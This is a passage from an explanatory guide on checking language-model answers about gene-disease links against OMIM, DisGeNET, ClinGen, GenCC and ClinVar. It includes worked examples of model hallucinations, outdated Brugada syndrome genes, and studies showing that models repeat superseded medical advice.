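Much-studied genes accumulate links simply because researchers have mentioned them alongside so many diseases. TNF, a gene central to inflammation, has links to more than 3,500 diseases, according to DISGENET's *Understanding DSI and DPI*. The R guide lists 68 diseases for LEPR from the curated sources and 453 from text mining of human studies. Only 99 of LEPR's links from all sources score 0.3 or higher, so at least 354 score lower. One of these, to pulmonary arterial hypertension, scores 0.10. If a language model generated the claim that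 LEPR causes this disease, a user who searched DisGeNET would find the pair and might take the claim as confirmed.

The 2020 figures give a rough idea of how often this could happen by accident. TNF then had links to more than 1,500 of the 21,838 diseases in the database, so a claim pairing TNF with a random disease had about a 7% chance of matching a record. Across all genes and conditions, the average chance was less than 0.2%. The real chance of an accidental match is probably higher, because language models usually name plausible diseases rather than random ones. Kim and colleagues also found that models name much-studied genes too often, and a DisGeNET match alone is the weakest evidence for these genes.

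DisGeNET's disease specificity index can warn a user about such genes:

DSI = log(D ÷ N) ÷ log(1 ÷ N)

Here D is the number of diseases linked to the gene and N is the number of diseases in the database. A gene linked to a single disease has an index of 1, and TNF has 0.23, the lowest value in the current range. When the index is low, a checker should give no weight to a low-scoring link until they have read the publication it comes from.

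### One paper, several databases

Agreement between OMIM and DisGeNET is weaker confirmation than it appears, because OMIM's work reaches DisGeNET through other databases even though OMIM is not a listed source. OMIM submits variants to ClinVar, and the Human Phenotype Ontology takes many of its gene-disease links from OMIM. In DisGeNET version 7.0, UniProt and MGD also used OMIM's disease terms, though this does not show that they copied its links.

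PhenPath, a database at the University of Bologna, gives an idea of how much OMIM, ClinVar and UniProt's list of human variants overlap. It included 5,337 gene-disease links from OMIM, 4,358 from ClinVar and 3,365 from UniProt, but only 5,729 different links in total. ClinVar and UniProt together added 392 links to OMIM's, so at least 91% of ClinVar's links and 88% of UniProt's were also in OMIM. These counts are several years old. Some of the agreement must come from curators reading the same papers independently, but two readings of one paper are still only one piece of evidence about the disease.

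DisGeNET's sources also overlap. GenCC includes grades from ClinGen and Orphanet, and DisGeNET lists all three as curated sources. Unless the company removes such duplicates, one ClinGen grade can count twice towards the curated component. The paper behind that grade may also count towards the literature component.

Suppose researchers publish a paper linking a gene to a disease in a single family. OMIM's staff might add the link with a question mark, the researchers might submit the variant to ClinVar, Orphanet might list the gene, and text mining might pick up the abstract. A user would then find the link in OMIM and in three of DisGeNET's sources, all based on one family. DisGeNET's evidence table gives the PubMed number of each publication, so the user can see this by counting distinct papers instead of databases.

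### How often text mining is wrong

Independent estimates of the accuracy of DisGeNET's current software are hard to find, but the company has advertised an F-score of 92%. If precision and recall were equal, 8% of the extracted statements would be wrong. A link supported by 50 papers can still be correct if the software misread a few of them, but a link that rests on one misread sentence is false. Errors should therefore be most common among links that score 0.1, which are also the most likely to support an invented claim.

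In version 26.1, DISGENET changed the software to keep sentences that report results and drop those that only state a hypothesis or describe a method. To train it, the company had language models propose links in sentences from the literature and experts review the proposals. The change should remove a common source of error, but the software can still pass on a false finding from a sentence it reads correctly.

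The closest outside comparison is a text-mined database called DISEASES. Grissa, Junge and colleagues (2022), in *Diseases 2.0*, give curated links five stars and text-mined links at most four, because they consider text mining less reliable than manual curation. They also removed 826 papers believed to come from paper mills, which sell fabricated research, and 630 articles that mentioned more than 200 genes or diseases.

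Their test also shows why a single error rate is hard to establish. Grissa and colleagues took 7,005 links derived from curated databases as the truth. They counted a text-mined link as false if its gene and disease both appeared in that set but not as a pair. Some of the links counted as false were probably real but not yet recorded, which would make text mining look worse than it is.

Text mining also produces DisGeNET's labels for the type of link, such as "causal mutation", "susceptibility mutation" and "altered expression". These labels are probably less reliable than the links themselves, because the models in the relation-extraction benchmark described earlier were much worse at grading a link's strength than at detecting the link.

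### Which filters to use

A user can best check a causal claim by selecting ClinGen and GenCC as sources and then reading the grade. The "curated" filter is too broad for this, because it includes drug-response data from ClinPGX and, at least in version 7.0, ClinVar variants labelled as risk factors. That version also left out links that ClinGen had classed as refuted but kept those it had classed as disputed. A curated hit could therefore be a link that experts doubt, and a refuted link could look the same as one that nobody had examined. ClinGen's website shows both disputed and refuted links.

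The curated filter evidently removes records from the results without recalculating the score, so a high minimum score does not make the filter any stricter. In the R guide, a search limited to curated sources returns the association between LEPR and diabetes with one publication and a score of 0.9, the same score as in a search of all sources.

The GWAS Catalog, FinnGen and UK Biobank are the best filters for checking a claim that a gene raises the risk of a disease, because they hold the results of association studies. Grissa and colleagues caution that the variants found in such studies are usually not the causal ones, so even a solid result may point to the wrong gene. This search should exclude ChEMBL and the Human Phenotype Ontology, because a drug target or a shared symptom is not evidence of raised risk.

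Checking a claim of a looser biological association requires the text-mined data. A minimum score of 0.3 is a reasonable start, because DISGENET describes links at 0.1 to 0.2 as having few publications or one or two inferred sources, and no expert curation. The user should then look for at least two separate studies and check their polarity. A link that fails this filter is unconfirmed but may still be true, since discoveries also start with one paper. Users with the free licence cannot see the text-mined links, but they can search DISEASES, which is open to everyone and updated weekly.

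Filters can also make a gene seem to be missing from DisGeNET. In one of the R guide's examples, a search of all sources returns a warning that the gene KCNG1 "is not in DISGENET". The search was limited to scores of at least 0.5, so the warning may mean only that none of KCNG1's links scored that high. Before treating a link as absent, a user should repeat the search without a minimum score.

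## Checking one answer step by step

A model's answer usually contains several statements, and a correct gene name can distract from errors in the others. In one sample answer that Lyu and colleagues published, GP-GPT named the right gene, GNMT, for glycine N-methyltransferase deficiency, a rare metabolic disorder. But it also wrongly described glycine as a precursor of GABA, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, which the body makes from glutamate.

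### The procedure

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Note whether each gene-disease link asserts a cause, a raised risk or only an association.
3. Convert gene names to approved symbols and disease names to database identifiers.
4. Look up the gene and the disease as a pair.
5. Read the grade of the evidence.
6. Open the paper behind the record, and any paper the model cited.
7. Record a verdict, with the sources searched and the date.

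The sentence "PSEN1, on chromosome 14, causes a dominant form of Alzheimer's disease" contains a location, a causal link and an inheritance pattern. Each needs to be judged separately, because a model can get one wrong and the others right.

The verb usually shows what type of link is claimed, so "is responsible for" means a cause and "predisposes to" means a raised risk. If the wording is vague, such as "linked" or "related", the checker should test the interpretation that someone is about to act on. A gene can raise or lower risk, and a database may list both effects for the same disease. OMIM's gene map from April 2023 lists IFNGR1 under both "protection against" tuberculosis and "susceptibility to" it, so finding the gene and the disease listed together does not confirm that the gene raises the risk.

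Searching HGNC's website for an older gene symbol returns the approved one, which OMIM also shows near the top of each gene's entry. Diseases are safer to identify by number than by name, because databases can use different names for the same disorder. OMIM's *Currarino Syndrome* calls the disorder a "syndrome" and GenCC's *MNX1* calls it a "triad", but both give the OMIM number 176450.

Looking up both the disease's entry and the gene's entry is useful because the first shows which other genes can cause the disease, and the second shows which other diseases the model might have confused with it. The grade then comes from OMIM's marks and, where a panel has assessed the link, from the validity class the panel gave it.

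If the model cited a paper, the checker should first make sure that the paper exists. They can then check whether it concerns the same gene and disease, whether the subjects were people or animals, whether its conclusion is as strong as the model's claim, and whether it was later corrected. For example, OMIM's reference list for Currarino syndrome includes a published erratum for one of the main papers.

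### The verdicts

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A record makes the same claim, at least as strongly | Variants in PSEN1 can cause familial Alzheimer's disease |
| Supported but weaker than stated | The link is on record, but with less certainty or a narrower meaning | PSEN1 is a proven cause of acne inversa (OMIM marks the link as provisional) |
| Contradicted | A reliable record is incompatible with the claim | PSEN1 is on chromosome 12 |
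| Not found | The sources searched contain no record either way | SMPD3 is associated with Legg-Perthes disease |
| Not checkable | The claim is too vague for any record to confirm or contradict | GPR107 "could be involved" in a patient's symptoms |

The label "contradicted" requires a record that cannot be true if the claim is true. A record of a different gene is not enough, because many diseases are linked to several genes. OMIM lists four genes (EGR2, MPZ, PMP22 and PRX) under one number for Dejerine-Sottas disease, a severe nerve disorder. A checker who stopped reading at EGR2 would wrongly reject an answer that named PRX.

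Adding up the verdicts does not give a useful score for the whole answer. An answer with four supported claims and the wrong inheritance pattern is mostly correct, but it could seriously mislead a couple planning to have children.

### A gene called CURS

Currarino syndrome affects the development of the lower spine and rectum. When Lyu and colleagues asked the base version of GP-GPT which genes were related to it, the answer described the syndrome as a rare congenital disorder "characterized by the presence of a sacral meningocele", a sac of spinal membrane that bulges near the base of the spine. The answer gave the gene as CURS, its location as 12q13.13 on chromosome 12, and its family as the CURS gene family.

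OMIM lists the gene as MNX1, at 7q36.3. The entry has a mapping key of 3 and no question mark, so the link is not provisional. OMIM's *Motor Neuron and Pancreas Homeobox 1; MNX1* confirms the approved symbol and location, and gives HLXB9 and HB9 as older names. The gene map also lists HOXHB9 and SCRA1. None of these sources lists CURS as a name for the gene.

| Claim | What OMIM contains | Verdict |
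|---|---|---|
| The disorder is congenital | The malformation arises in the embryo | Supported |
| It is rare | No figure for how common it is | Not found |
| A sacral meningocele characterises it | A meningocele is one possible feature | Supported but weaker than stated |
| The gene is CURS | The gene is MNX1, and CURS is not among its names | Contradicted |
| The gene is at 12q13.13 | It is at 7q36.3 | Contradicted |
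| CURS belongs to the CURS gene family | No record of such a gene to start from | Not checkable |

The classic signs of the syndrome are a malformed sacrum (the bone at the base of the spine), a mass in front of it, and a malformed anus or rectum. A meningocele is only one form the mass can take, so the model's description was too narrow.

Searching OMIM's entry for "12q" would produce a misleading match. The entry describes a mother with a rearrangement between 7q36 and 12q24, whose two affected children inherited a chromosome 7 with the end missing. Chromosome 12 was only the other half of the exchange, and 12q24 is a different location from 12q13.13. The model may have taken its location from a related gene, although there is no way to confirm this from the answer. OMIM's gene map places HOXC13 at 12q13.13, and HOXC13 and MNX1 are both homeobox genes, a large family that helps control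 how an embryo develops.

The evidence for MNX1 is strong. GenCC has a definitive classification from May 2023. Genomics England's *Currarino triad* rates the gene green, its highest level, and notes that not everyone with a harmful variant is affected. ClinGen's *Dosage Sensitivity Curation Page* addresses a slightly different question, whether losing one working copy of a gene is enough to cause disease, and finds sufficient evidence for this in MNX1. It cites a review that had counted 66 different MNX1 alterations by 2008.

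These sources are not fully independent, because ClinGen and OMIM both rely on a 2000 study by Hagan and colleagues. The study found MNX1 mutations in 20 of 21 patients with affected relatives but in only 2 of 7 patients without them. These results support the claim that MNX1 mutations cause Currarino syndrome, but saying the syndrome is "always due to MNX1" overstates the evidence. OMIM attributes only "at least some cases" to the gene.

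Lyu and colleagues' published reference answer to this question is also wrong. It gives the gene as GNMT, probably copied by mistake from another question in the same figure, where GNMT is the correct answer. If their scoring key had the same error, a model that correctly answered MNX1 would have lost the point. A checker who disagrees with an answer key should look up the gene before concluding that the model is wrong.

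### Three genes for one anaemia

GP-GPT's answer on haemolytic anaemia due to phosphofructokinase deficiency is harder to judge. In haemolytic anaemia, red blood cells break down too early. Phosphofructokinase is an enzyme that cells use to get energy from sugar. The model listed PFKL, PFKM and PFKM2. It called the disease autosomal recessive and described high levels of uric acid and triglycerides, a type of fat, in the blood. Lyu and colleagues present this as one of the model's better answers because it contains the reference gene, PFKL.

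OMIM's gene map links PFKL, at 21q22.3, to this anaemia, but only with a mapping key of 1 (an association whose underlying defect is unknown). Of the 12 lines in the map that begin with "Hemolytic anemia", ten have a key of 3. OMIM lists no separate number for the disease because it omits a disease's number when it is the same as the gene's, so this anaemia is described in the PFKL entry, 171860.

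PFKM is also a real gene, at 12q13.11, but OMIM lists it for a different disease, glycogen storage disease VII, with a key of 3. This disease mainly affects muscle, but patients can also have some haemolysis because red blood cells contain both the muscle and liver forms of the enzyme, made from PFKM and PFKL respectively. It was therefore reasonable for the answer to mention PFKM, but it should have named glycogen storage disease VII.

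PFKM2 does not appear on either line. Humans have a third phosphofructokinase gene, but its symbol is PFKP. The most likely explanation is that the model added a number to a real symbol, as GPT-3.5 did when it counted from OPA1 to OPA50. A checker should search HGNC, including old and alternative symbols, before concluding that the gene is invented.

| Claim | What OMIM's gene map contains | Verdict |
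|---|---|---|
| PFKL is related to the disease | An association, with the defect unknown | Supported |
| PFKL causes the disease (if a reader takes "related" that way) | The same line | Supported but weaker than stated |
| PFKM is related to the disease | A firm link to glycogen storage disease VII | Not found for this disease |
| PFKM2 is related to the disease | No such symbol on either line | Not found |
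| The disease is recessive | No inheritance pattern on the line | Not found |
| Uric acid and triglycerides are high | No symptoms or laboratory results | Not found |

The last two verdicts apply only to the gene map, which does not contain that kind of information. The next step would be to read the full entries for PFKL and glycogen storage disease VII to check whether the model had combined their descriptions.

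The test gave GP-GPT credit for including PFKL and did not penalise the other two symbols. A person who answered only "PFKM", the gene with the stronger link to a phosphofructokinase deficiency, would have scored nothing.

### How matching goes wrong

Many apparent errors are only differences in naming. The text of OMIM's Currarino entry mostly uses the old symbol HLXB9, while the table above it uses MNX1. OMIM's gene map does not always list the approved symbol first. For example, the 2023 map lists TNFSF5 before the approved symbol, CD40LG, for an X-linked immune deficiency.

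GP-GPT also gave an old name when Lyu and colleagues asked about "immunodeficiency due to defect in MAPBP-interacting protein". It answered "MAPBP-interacting protein", and the reference answer was LAMTOR2. OMIM lists MAPBPIP as another symbol for LAMTOR2, so a checker who converted the names would mark the answer right, although a program that compared the two strings would mark it wrong. But the model had only repeated words from the question, so its answer is no evidence that it could identify the gene.

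Conversely, one symbol can refer to more than one gene. FH is the approved symbol of a gene on chromosome 1 that causes fumarase deficiency, a metabolic disorder. OMIM also lists FH as an old symbol for LDLR, on chromosome 19, because doctors use the same letters for familial hypercholesterolaemia, or inherited high cholesterol. MADD is the symbol of one gene and an alternative symbol for three others, ETFA, ETFB and ETFDH. HGF is the symbol of a gene linked to deafness and an old name for IL6. A reader can tell FH from LDLR by their OMIM numbers, 136850 and 606945.

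Merging the subtypes of a disease makes a model look more accurate than it is. OMIM's numbered forms of recessive deafness run up to 120, and most of those with a known cause involve different genes. If a checker files them all under "deafness", an answer that names the wrong gene for a particular form will still match. OMIM links GJB2 to both a dominant form (601544) and a recessive form (220290), so a checker needs to know the inheritance pattern to check a claim about GJB2 properly.

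When an answer gives the right gene but the wrong inheritance pattern, the error is especially easy to miss because the gene and disease names both match. Databases can contain this error too. One GenCC evaluation of MNX1 and Currarino syndrome, from February 2020, labels the disorder recessive, but GenCC's definitive classification, OMIM and Genomics England all describe it as dominant. Two other MNX1 evaluations from the same day, both for diabetes in newborns, are also labelled recessive, so someone may have applied that label to all three. An answer that Currarino syndrome is recessive could therefore be supported with a GenCC citation, but the right verdict would still be "contradicted". A parent with the variant who believed the answer would badly underestimate the risk to their children.

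It also helps to check whether a disease name includes the word "somatic", which means that the mutation arose in the patient's body during life. OMIM lists KRAS under "Gastric cancer, somatic", so this entry does not support a claim that people inherit stomach cancer through KRAS.

### After an empty search

A claim can be true even if one database has no record of it. For example, an archived copy of OMIM's entry for the gene MNX1 lists only one disease, Currarino syndrome. If a model claimed that recessive variants in MNX1 cause permanent neonatal diabetes, which begins in the first months of life, a checker who used only that copy might think the link was invented. But GenCC has classified the evidence for the link as strong since 2020.

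After an empty search in OMIM, the following order works well because it starts with the sources that grade the evidence.

- **ClinGen** may have a validity class, including "disputed" or "refuted", which would change the verdict from "not found".
- **GenCC** adds grades from other expert groups, as it does for MNX1 and diabetes.
- **Orphanet**, a European catalogue of rare diseases, may list the disease under another name. It is also a good place to check how common a disease is, which OMIM often does not cover.
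- **GeneReviews**, a collection of expert-written chapters on genetic diseases, is useful for inheritance, penetrance and the share of patients that each gene accounts for.
- **PubMed** may contain a paper that no curator has added to a database yet.

A PubMed search should include the old names. A key 1998 paper on Currarino syndrome is titled "A homeobox gene, HLXB9, is the major locus for dominantly inherited sacral agenesis". A search of titles for "MNX1" and "Currarino" would miss it.

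If all of these searches return nothing under any name, it is reasonable to treat the claim as an invented link and not rely on it. The written verdict should still be "not found", with the sources and the date, so that someone can repeat the search. The list of sources also lets readers judge how strong the result is, since finding nothing in one database is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in six.

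### When OMIM and DisGeNET disagree

The two databases are often consistent even when their entries differ. DisGeNET may list an association that OMIM leaves out because nobody has shown that variants in the gene cause the disease. The claim "the gene is associated with the disease" is then supported, subject to the quality of the papers, but "the gene causes the disease" is not found. Which database to follow depends on whether the claim is about association or causation.

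| Claim | Source to follow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The gene causes a single-gene disease | OMIM, with ClinGen's grade if there is one | DisGeNET's score does not separate causes from other links |
| The disease is dominant, recessive or X-linked | OMIM, checked against ClinGen or GenCC | A DisGeNET score contains no inheritance pattern |
| The gene raises the risk of a common disease | The association studies in DisGeNET | Most such results are outside OMIM's main purpose |
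| The gene has some biological association with the disease | The individual papers listed in DisGeNET | OMIM is selective and leaves out most of these |

A low DisGeNET score is a poor reason to reject a cause that OMIM's staff have accepted, since a rare disease may have only a few papers. A high score also doesn't justify treating a provisional OMIM link as established. If DisGeNET's curated sources include a link that ClinGen has classed as disputed, the checker should follow ClinGen unless another expert group has more recently reached a different conclusion, in which case the verdict should mention both.

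### Claims about a single variant

A gene can be a well-established cause of a disease while a particular variant in it is harmless. To check a claim about one variant, the checker should search ClinVar for the variant's full name, including the reference sequence, because the same change can have different numbers in different versions of a gene. ClinVar shows a classification, from "benign" to "pathogenic", and a review status of zero to four stars.

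| Stars | Review status |
|---|---|
| 4 | The classification comes from a practice guideline |
| 3 | An expert panel has reviewed the variant |
| 2 | Two or more submitters explained their criteria, and they agree |
| 1 | Only one submitter explained its criteria, or several did and they disagree |
| 0 | No submitter explained its criteria, or there is no classification |

The stars show how thoroughly people have reviewed the variant, not how harmful it is, so a harmless variant can have three stars. One star can mean a single opinion or an open disagreement, and the checker has to read the label to know which. Even classifications that submitters agree on can be wrong, as the review of common ClinVar variants described earlier found.

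A model's statement that a variant "is pathogenic" is supported if an expert panel has classified the variant that way for the same disease. If the classification comes from a single submitter, the evidence is usually weaker than the statement implies. If ClinVar classifies the variant as "uncertain significance", a confident answer of either "pathogenic" or "benign" overstates the evidence. The verdict should also include the date of the last evaluation.

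### When a clinical geneticist has to decide

The procedure can establish whether a general statement about a gene is well supported, but not what the statement means for a particular person. GenCC warns that its information is not for diagnosis or medical decisions without review by a genetics professional, and the same caution applies to a verdict based on it.

In Currarino syndrome, according to OMIM, 39% of people with one altered copy of MNX1 are severely affected, 28% have changes that appear only on X-rays, and 4% have no signs. In one family, three relatives without symptoms had tumours in front of the sacrum, and another relative's tumour had become malignant. A parent without symptoms may therefore carry the variant and need a scan. Whether to scan is a decision for a doctor who has examined the family.

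A negative test also needs interpretation, because it does not rule out the syndrome. Hagan and colleagues found no MNX1 mutation in five of the seven patients without affected relatives. A clinical geneticist should also make the decision when expert groups grade a link differently, a variant is of uncertain significance, or a patient's symptoms do not fit the disease the gene is known to cause. The checker can help by giving the geneticist the list of claims, with the record behind each verdict, instead of the model's original answer.

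## Checking whether an answer is out of date

A gene-disease link can look convincing when researchers publish it and turn out to be wrong ten years later. A model trained on the early papers may still repeat the link and cite those papers correctly. Confirming that the papers exist will not expose the error, so the checker also has to compare dates.

### Twenty genes for one heart condition

Brugada syndrome is an inherited heart rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. It affects about one person in 2,000 and is dominant when it runs in families. By 2017 researchers had reported 23 genes as causes, and 30 accredited laboratories offered tests covering between 3 and 23 genes. *Reappraisal of Reported Genes for Sudden Arrhythmic Death* (Hosseini, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the 21 genes that had at least two supporting publications and appeared on at least three of the tests. Three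 teams separately applied ClinGen's grading rules and agreed on every gene. They graded SCN5A as definitive and the other 20 as limited. A panel of nine specialists then voted unanimously to reclassify all 20 as disputed.

For 19 of those 20 genes, the original researchers picked the gene because it seemed biologically plausible, then looked for rare variants in patients. Early studies typically judged rarity from only 100 to 1,000 healthy people. Larger public databases later showed that some of the variants were too common. One suspected variant, in KCNJ8, occurs in about one person in 250. If it caused the syndrome in every carrier, the syndrome would be at least eight times as common as it is. The first paper on SCN5A was also a small study of a plausible gene, but later work confirmed the link. In one comparison, 20.4% of patients had a rare SCN5A variant, against 2.4% of healthy people.

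Because of this error, a relative with a harmless variant in a disputed gene could get an unwarranted diagnosis or even an unnecessary implanted defibrillator.

ClinGen's specialists reviewed at least seven of the disputed genes again in 2025. GenCC's website has most of the results, and Monarch Initiative's *Brugada syndrome* has the result for SCN3B.

| Gene | Latest review | Class now | Source |
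|---|---|---|---|
| RANGRF | 28 October 2025 | Refuted | GenCC |
| SCN3B | December 2025 | Refuted | Monarch Initiative |
| SCN10A | 8 July 2025 | Disputed | GenCC |
| KCNE3 | 22 July 2025 | Disputed | GenCC |
| ABCC9 | 28 October 2025 | Disputed | GenCC |
| CACNA1C | 2025 | Disputed | GenCC |
| CACNB2 | 24 June 2025 | Disputed, for a broader group of heart diseases | GenCC |

None of the seven genes received a higher classification. A variant that disables RANGRF is too common to be a dominant cause of Brugada syndrome, and nobody had reported a new RANGRF variant in a patient with the syndrome since 2017. SCN10A variants may still modify the risk alongside other genes.

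Newer publications still repeat the old list. *Pathogenesis and Clinical Characteristics of Hereditary Arrhythmia Diseases*, a review from October 2024, counts 21 "pathogenic genes" for Brugada syndrome and names only five as lacking evidence. According to the Monarch Initiative, the GeneReviews chapter still says that a harmful variant in SCN5A or any of 42 other genes can establish the diagnosis. *Brugada Syndrome*, a review from November 2025, reports that doctors find a damaging SCN5A variant in only about a fifth of patients, which makes a long list tempting. A current answer to "which genes cause Brugada syndrome?" should therefore name SCN5A and add that most patients have no known single-gene cause.

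### How fast the facts change

By January 2026, OMIM had linked 5,045 genes to a phenotype, according to *How many diseases are linked to specific genes?*. The number of OMIM phenotypes with a known molecular basis had risen by 4,142 over the previous fifteen years, or about 276 a year. A model can therefore miss a few hundred diseases for each year since its training data ended.

Researchers disagree about whether discovery is slowing. *Advancing Risk Gene Discovery Across the Allele Frequency Spectrum* reports that new gene-disease associations in DisGeNET fell by more than 90% between 2011 and 2024, and that OMIM slowed similarly. But Hamosh's April 2026 figure of about 250 new phenotypes a year is close to OMIM's fifteen-year average. The pace also varies by field. *RetiGene, a comprehensive gene atlas for inherited retinal diseases* reports that discoveries in its field peaked at about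 26 genes a year and then fell to about 8, with 6 in 2024. New associations can also arrive in large batches, such as the 141 for rare diseases that one British project reported (Moran, 2025, *UK research effort finds 141 new rare disease-gene associations*).

Old links also lose support outside cardiology. In *Advancing clinical validity curation and disease naming in hereditary cancer*, Plon, Baker and colleagues describe how a ClinGen panel re-examined cancer links that ClinGen had published in 2018. The panel reviewed 58 genes for breast and ovarian cancer and downgraded 20 links, 15 of them to refuted. The main reason was new evidence from large studies comparing patients with healthy people. The panel also reviewed 42 links for colon cancer and polyposis, downgrading three and raising four to definitive.

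Classifications of single variants change more often, though the figures depend on what researchers count as a change. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* followed 16,857 ClinVar variants connected with inherited metabolic disorders. Between April 2014 and December 2020, 3,772 of them (22%) changed category. Of the 4,917 variants listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, 34% changed, but this figure includes variants that only gained a review star, and most changes were towards stronger evidence. Only about 8% of the 4,917 moved towards weaker evidence, which could turn a correct answer into a false alarm.

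*Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* reports a far lower rate. Submitters had revised only 0.79% of the 571,850 classifications that laboratories and others sent to ClinVar between January 2016 and July 2019. This study covered a shorter period and counted only changes that submitters made to their own classifications, whereas a variant's overall category can also change when a new laboratory submits a classification. About three-quarters of the revisions to "uncertain" classifications were towards "benign".

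A low reclassification rate can also mean that nobody has re-examined the variants. *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases* describes a deliberate re-examination of 1,425 variants. More than 40% of those reported by 2017, at least five years before the re-examination, received a new classification. The rate was 35% for variants reported in 2018 and as low as 4.6% for later ones.

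Gene and disease names also change. The gene that older papers call ATP5A1 is now ATP5F1A, and OMIM lists both symbols under the number 164360. An answer that uses the old symbol is out of date only in its wording. For diseases, the re-examination that Plon and colleagues describe introduced names such as "BRCA1-related cancer predisposition", which a search for "hereditary breast cancer" might not find.

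### Why models keep the old version

ClinGen classed the link between RANGRF and Brugada syndrome as disputed in 2017 and refuted it in October 2025. A model with a training cut-off in mid-2025 cannot have learned of the refutation, but it could have learned of the dispute, so the cut-off does not explain why it might still call RANGRF a cause of the syndrome. A likelier explanation is that the training text contains many papers making the original claim and only a few correcting it.

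Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found some direct evidence for this in the public training data of OLMo 2, a general model. They searched the data for the titles of medical reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, which summarise the evidence on a question and are often updated. The titles of older reviews appeared more often, probably because other writers have had more time to cite them.

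Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on answers in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that had changed. Each question named the year of the newer guideline and offered five answers: that guideline's advice, the advice from an older version, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know". The last column below is calculated from their results.

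| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong advice | Outdated share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 85% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 71% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 55% |

If the models had picked wrong advice at random, a third of it would have been outdated. The actual share was much higher, so many of the errors probably came from old text rather than from missing information. Medical training did not remove the problem. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma chose both the current and the outdated advice slightly more often than the Gemma model of the same size.

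Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cut-off. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in training text. Vladika and colleagues saw a similar decline for reviews published after 2016, although they put the cut-off of all their models at 2023. Facts from the few years before the cut-off therefore need almost as much checking as facts from after it.

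Vladika and colleagues also found that, on 512 questions where Cochrane's conclusion had changed, eight models gave the superseded conclusion between 32.0% and 40.6% of the time. The biomedical models PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral did so about 37% of the time. This result is less convincing than it looks, because guessing among the three possible answers would have produced the old conclusion about a third of the time.

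The closest test in genetics is *CGBench* (2025), which compared models' evidence codes for variants with those of expert curators. For curations published before November 2024, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.393 and LLaMA 4 had 0.368. For later curations, both had 0.267 (±0.114), so the drop could be due to chance. None of these experiments covered gene-disease links that experts had downgraded, and it remains unclear how often current models repeat them.

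### Comparing the dates

1. Find the model's training cut-off in the developer's documentation.
2. Find the date of the database record's last revision.
3. Find the date of the latest expert review of the link.
4. Check whether the classification changed, and whether it did so before or after the cut-off.

A model's release date is a poor substitute for its training cut-off. Mistral 24B, which Vladika and colleagues tested, came out in January 2025 with a cut-off in 2023. A specialised model can have two relevant dates, because its developers may have added biomedical data that are older or newer than the general model's training text. Asking the model for its cut-off is unreliable, because it generates the date the same way as any other answer.

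It is also unwise to ask a model what experts believed in a certain year. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in their questions to match the older guideline, accuracy fell to 25–54% of its level for the current guideline.

A record's revision date shows only when someone edited it, perhaps to correct a spelling. The date of the expert review is more informative, but GenCC gives two dates for each classification, "evaluated" and "submitted", and they can be years apart. For example, one GenCC classification of SCN5A and Brugada syndrome was evaluated in April 2018 and submitted in December 2020. The evaluation date is the one to use because it is when the experts considered the evidence.

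Suppose a model has a cut-off of June 2025.

| Model's statement | What the dates show | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| RANGRF causes Brugada syndrome | ClinGen disputed the link in 2017 and refuted it in October 2025 | Already doubtful at the cut-off, now contradicted |
| The link between RANGRF and Brugada syndrome is disputed | ClinGen refuted it after the cut-off | Correct at the cut-off, now out of date |
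| The link between SCN10A and Brugada syndrome is disputed | ClinGen reviewed it after the cut-off without changing the class | Still current |

If the latest expert review is several years old, the checker should search PubMed for papers published since then. A new paper does not overturn the panel's grade, but it may be a reason to call the grade provisional.

For a variant, the date on the patient's laboratory report matters too. Ravi, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reclassification Is All You Missed*, built a system that compares a variant's ClinVar classification at the time of the test with the current one. They ran it on 3.9 million public posts from Reddit health communities. It selected 11,253 about earlier genetic results and found 123 possible changes, including five from "uncertain" to "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic". The researchers had not confirmed these as reclassifications.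 Some may only reflect disagreement between laboratories, because the system compared one laboratory's earlier submission with ClinVar's current overall classification.

Patients often do not hear about such changes. In a survey that Ravi and colleagues cite, 40% of cancer genetic counsellors and 12.5% of oncologists said they often recontacted patients. *Imprecision medicine* examined the health records of 5,158 patients and found that at least 1.6% of the variant classifications were out of date compared with ClinVar. In 26 cases, the laboratory had updated ClinVar but nobody had told the patient. Even a model with current knowledge may therefore give an outdated interpretation if the patient gives it an old report, so the patient should ask the clinic or laboratory whether the classification has changed.

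### What DisGeNET's Historical Score can show

Version 26.2 of DisGeNET, from June 2026, introduced a Historical Score, which recalculates a link's score from the evidence available in a chosen year or range of years. A checker can compare the score at the model's cut-off with today's. If most of the support appeared after the cut-off, the model had little chance of learning the link. A search limited to recent years can also show whether anyone has added evidence for an old claim. If a link has many points from before 2013 and none since, researchers may have abandoned it, as happened with several Brugada genes.

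The Historical Score does not reproduce what a DisGeNET user would have seen at the time. According to DISGENET, when a curated record has both a publication date and a date it entered the source database, the score uses the earlier date. If curators added a 2010 paper in 2024, the score can count it from 2010.

Contradictory findings do not lower a link's DISGENET score, so the score can stay high after experts have refuted the link. DISGENET's polarity labels and its evidence timeline, added in version 26.1, are more useful for spotting a discredited link, but ClinGen's current classification is a better check than either.

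### When the database is out of date

A recently released file can contain old data. The public copy of OMIM's gene map in a Monarch data release from September 2025 is marked "Generated: 2023-04-30" near the top, so it was more than two years old when Monarch released it. It lists KCNE3 under "?Brugada syndrome 6" and doesn't show that ClinGen had disputed the link. A model could look up every answer in this copy and still miss all the links added since April 2023. Checking the date inside the file, rather than the download date, shows how old the data is.

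Copies of ClinVar go out of date especially quickly. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* counted entries for 24 genes that matter in cancer testing and found 52.2% more in March 2024 than in March 2022. In March 2024, a two-year-old copy would have lacked about a third of the entries for these genes.

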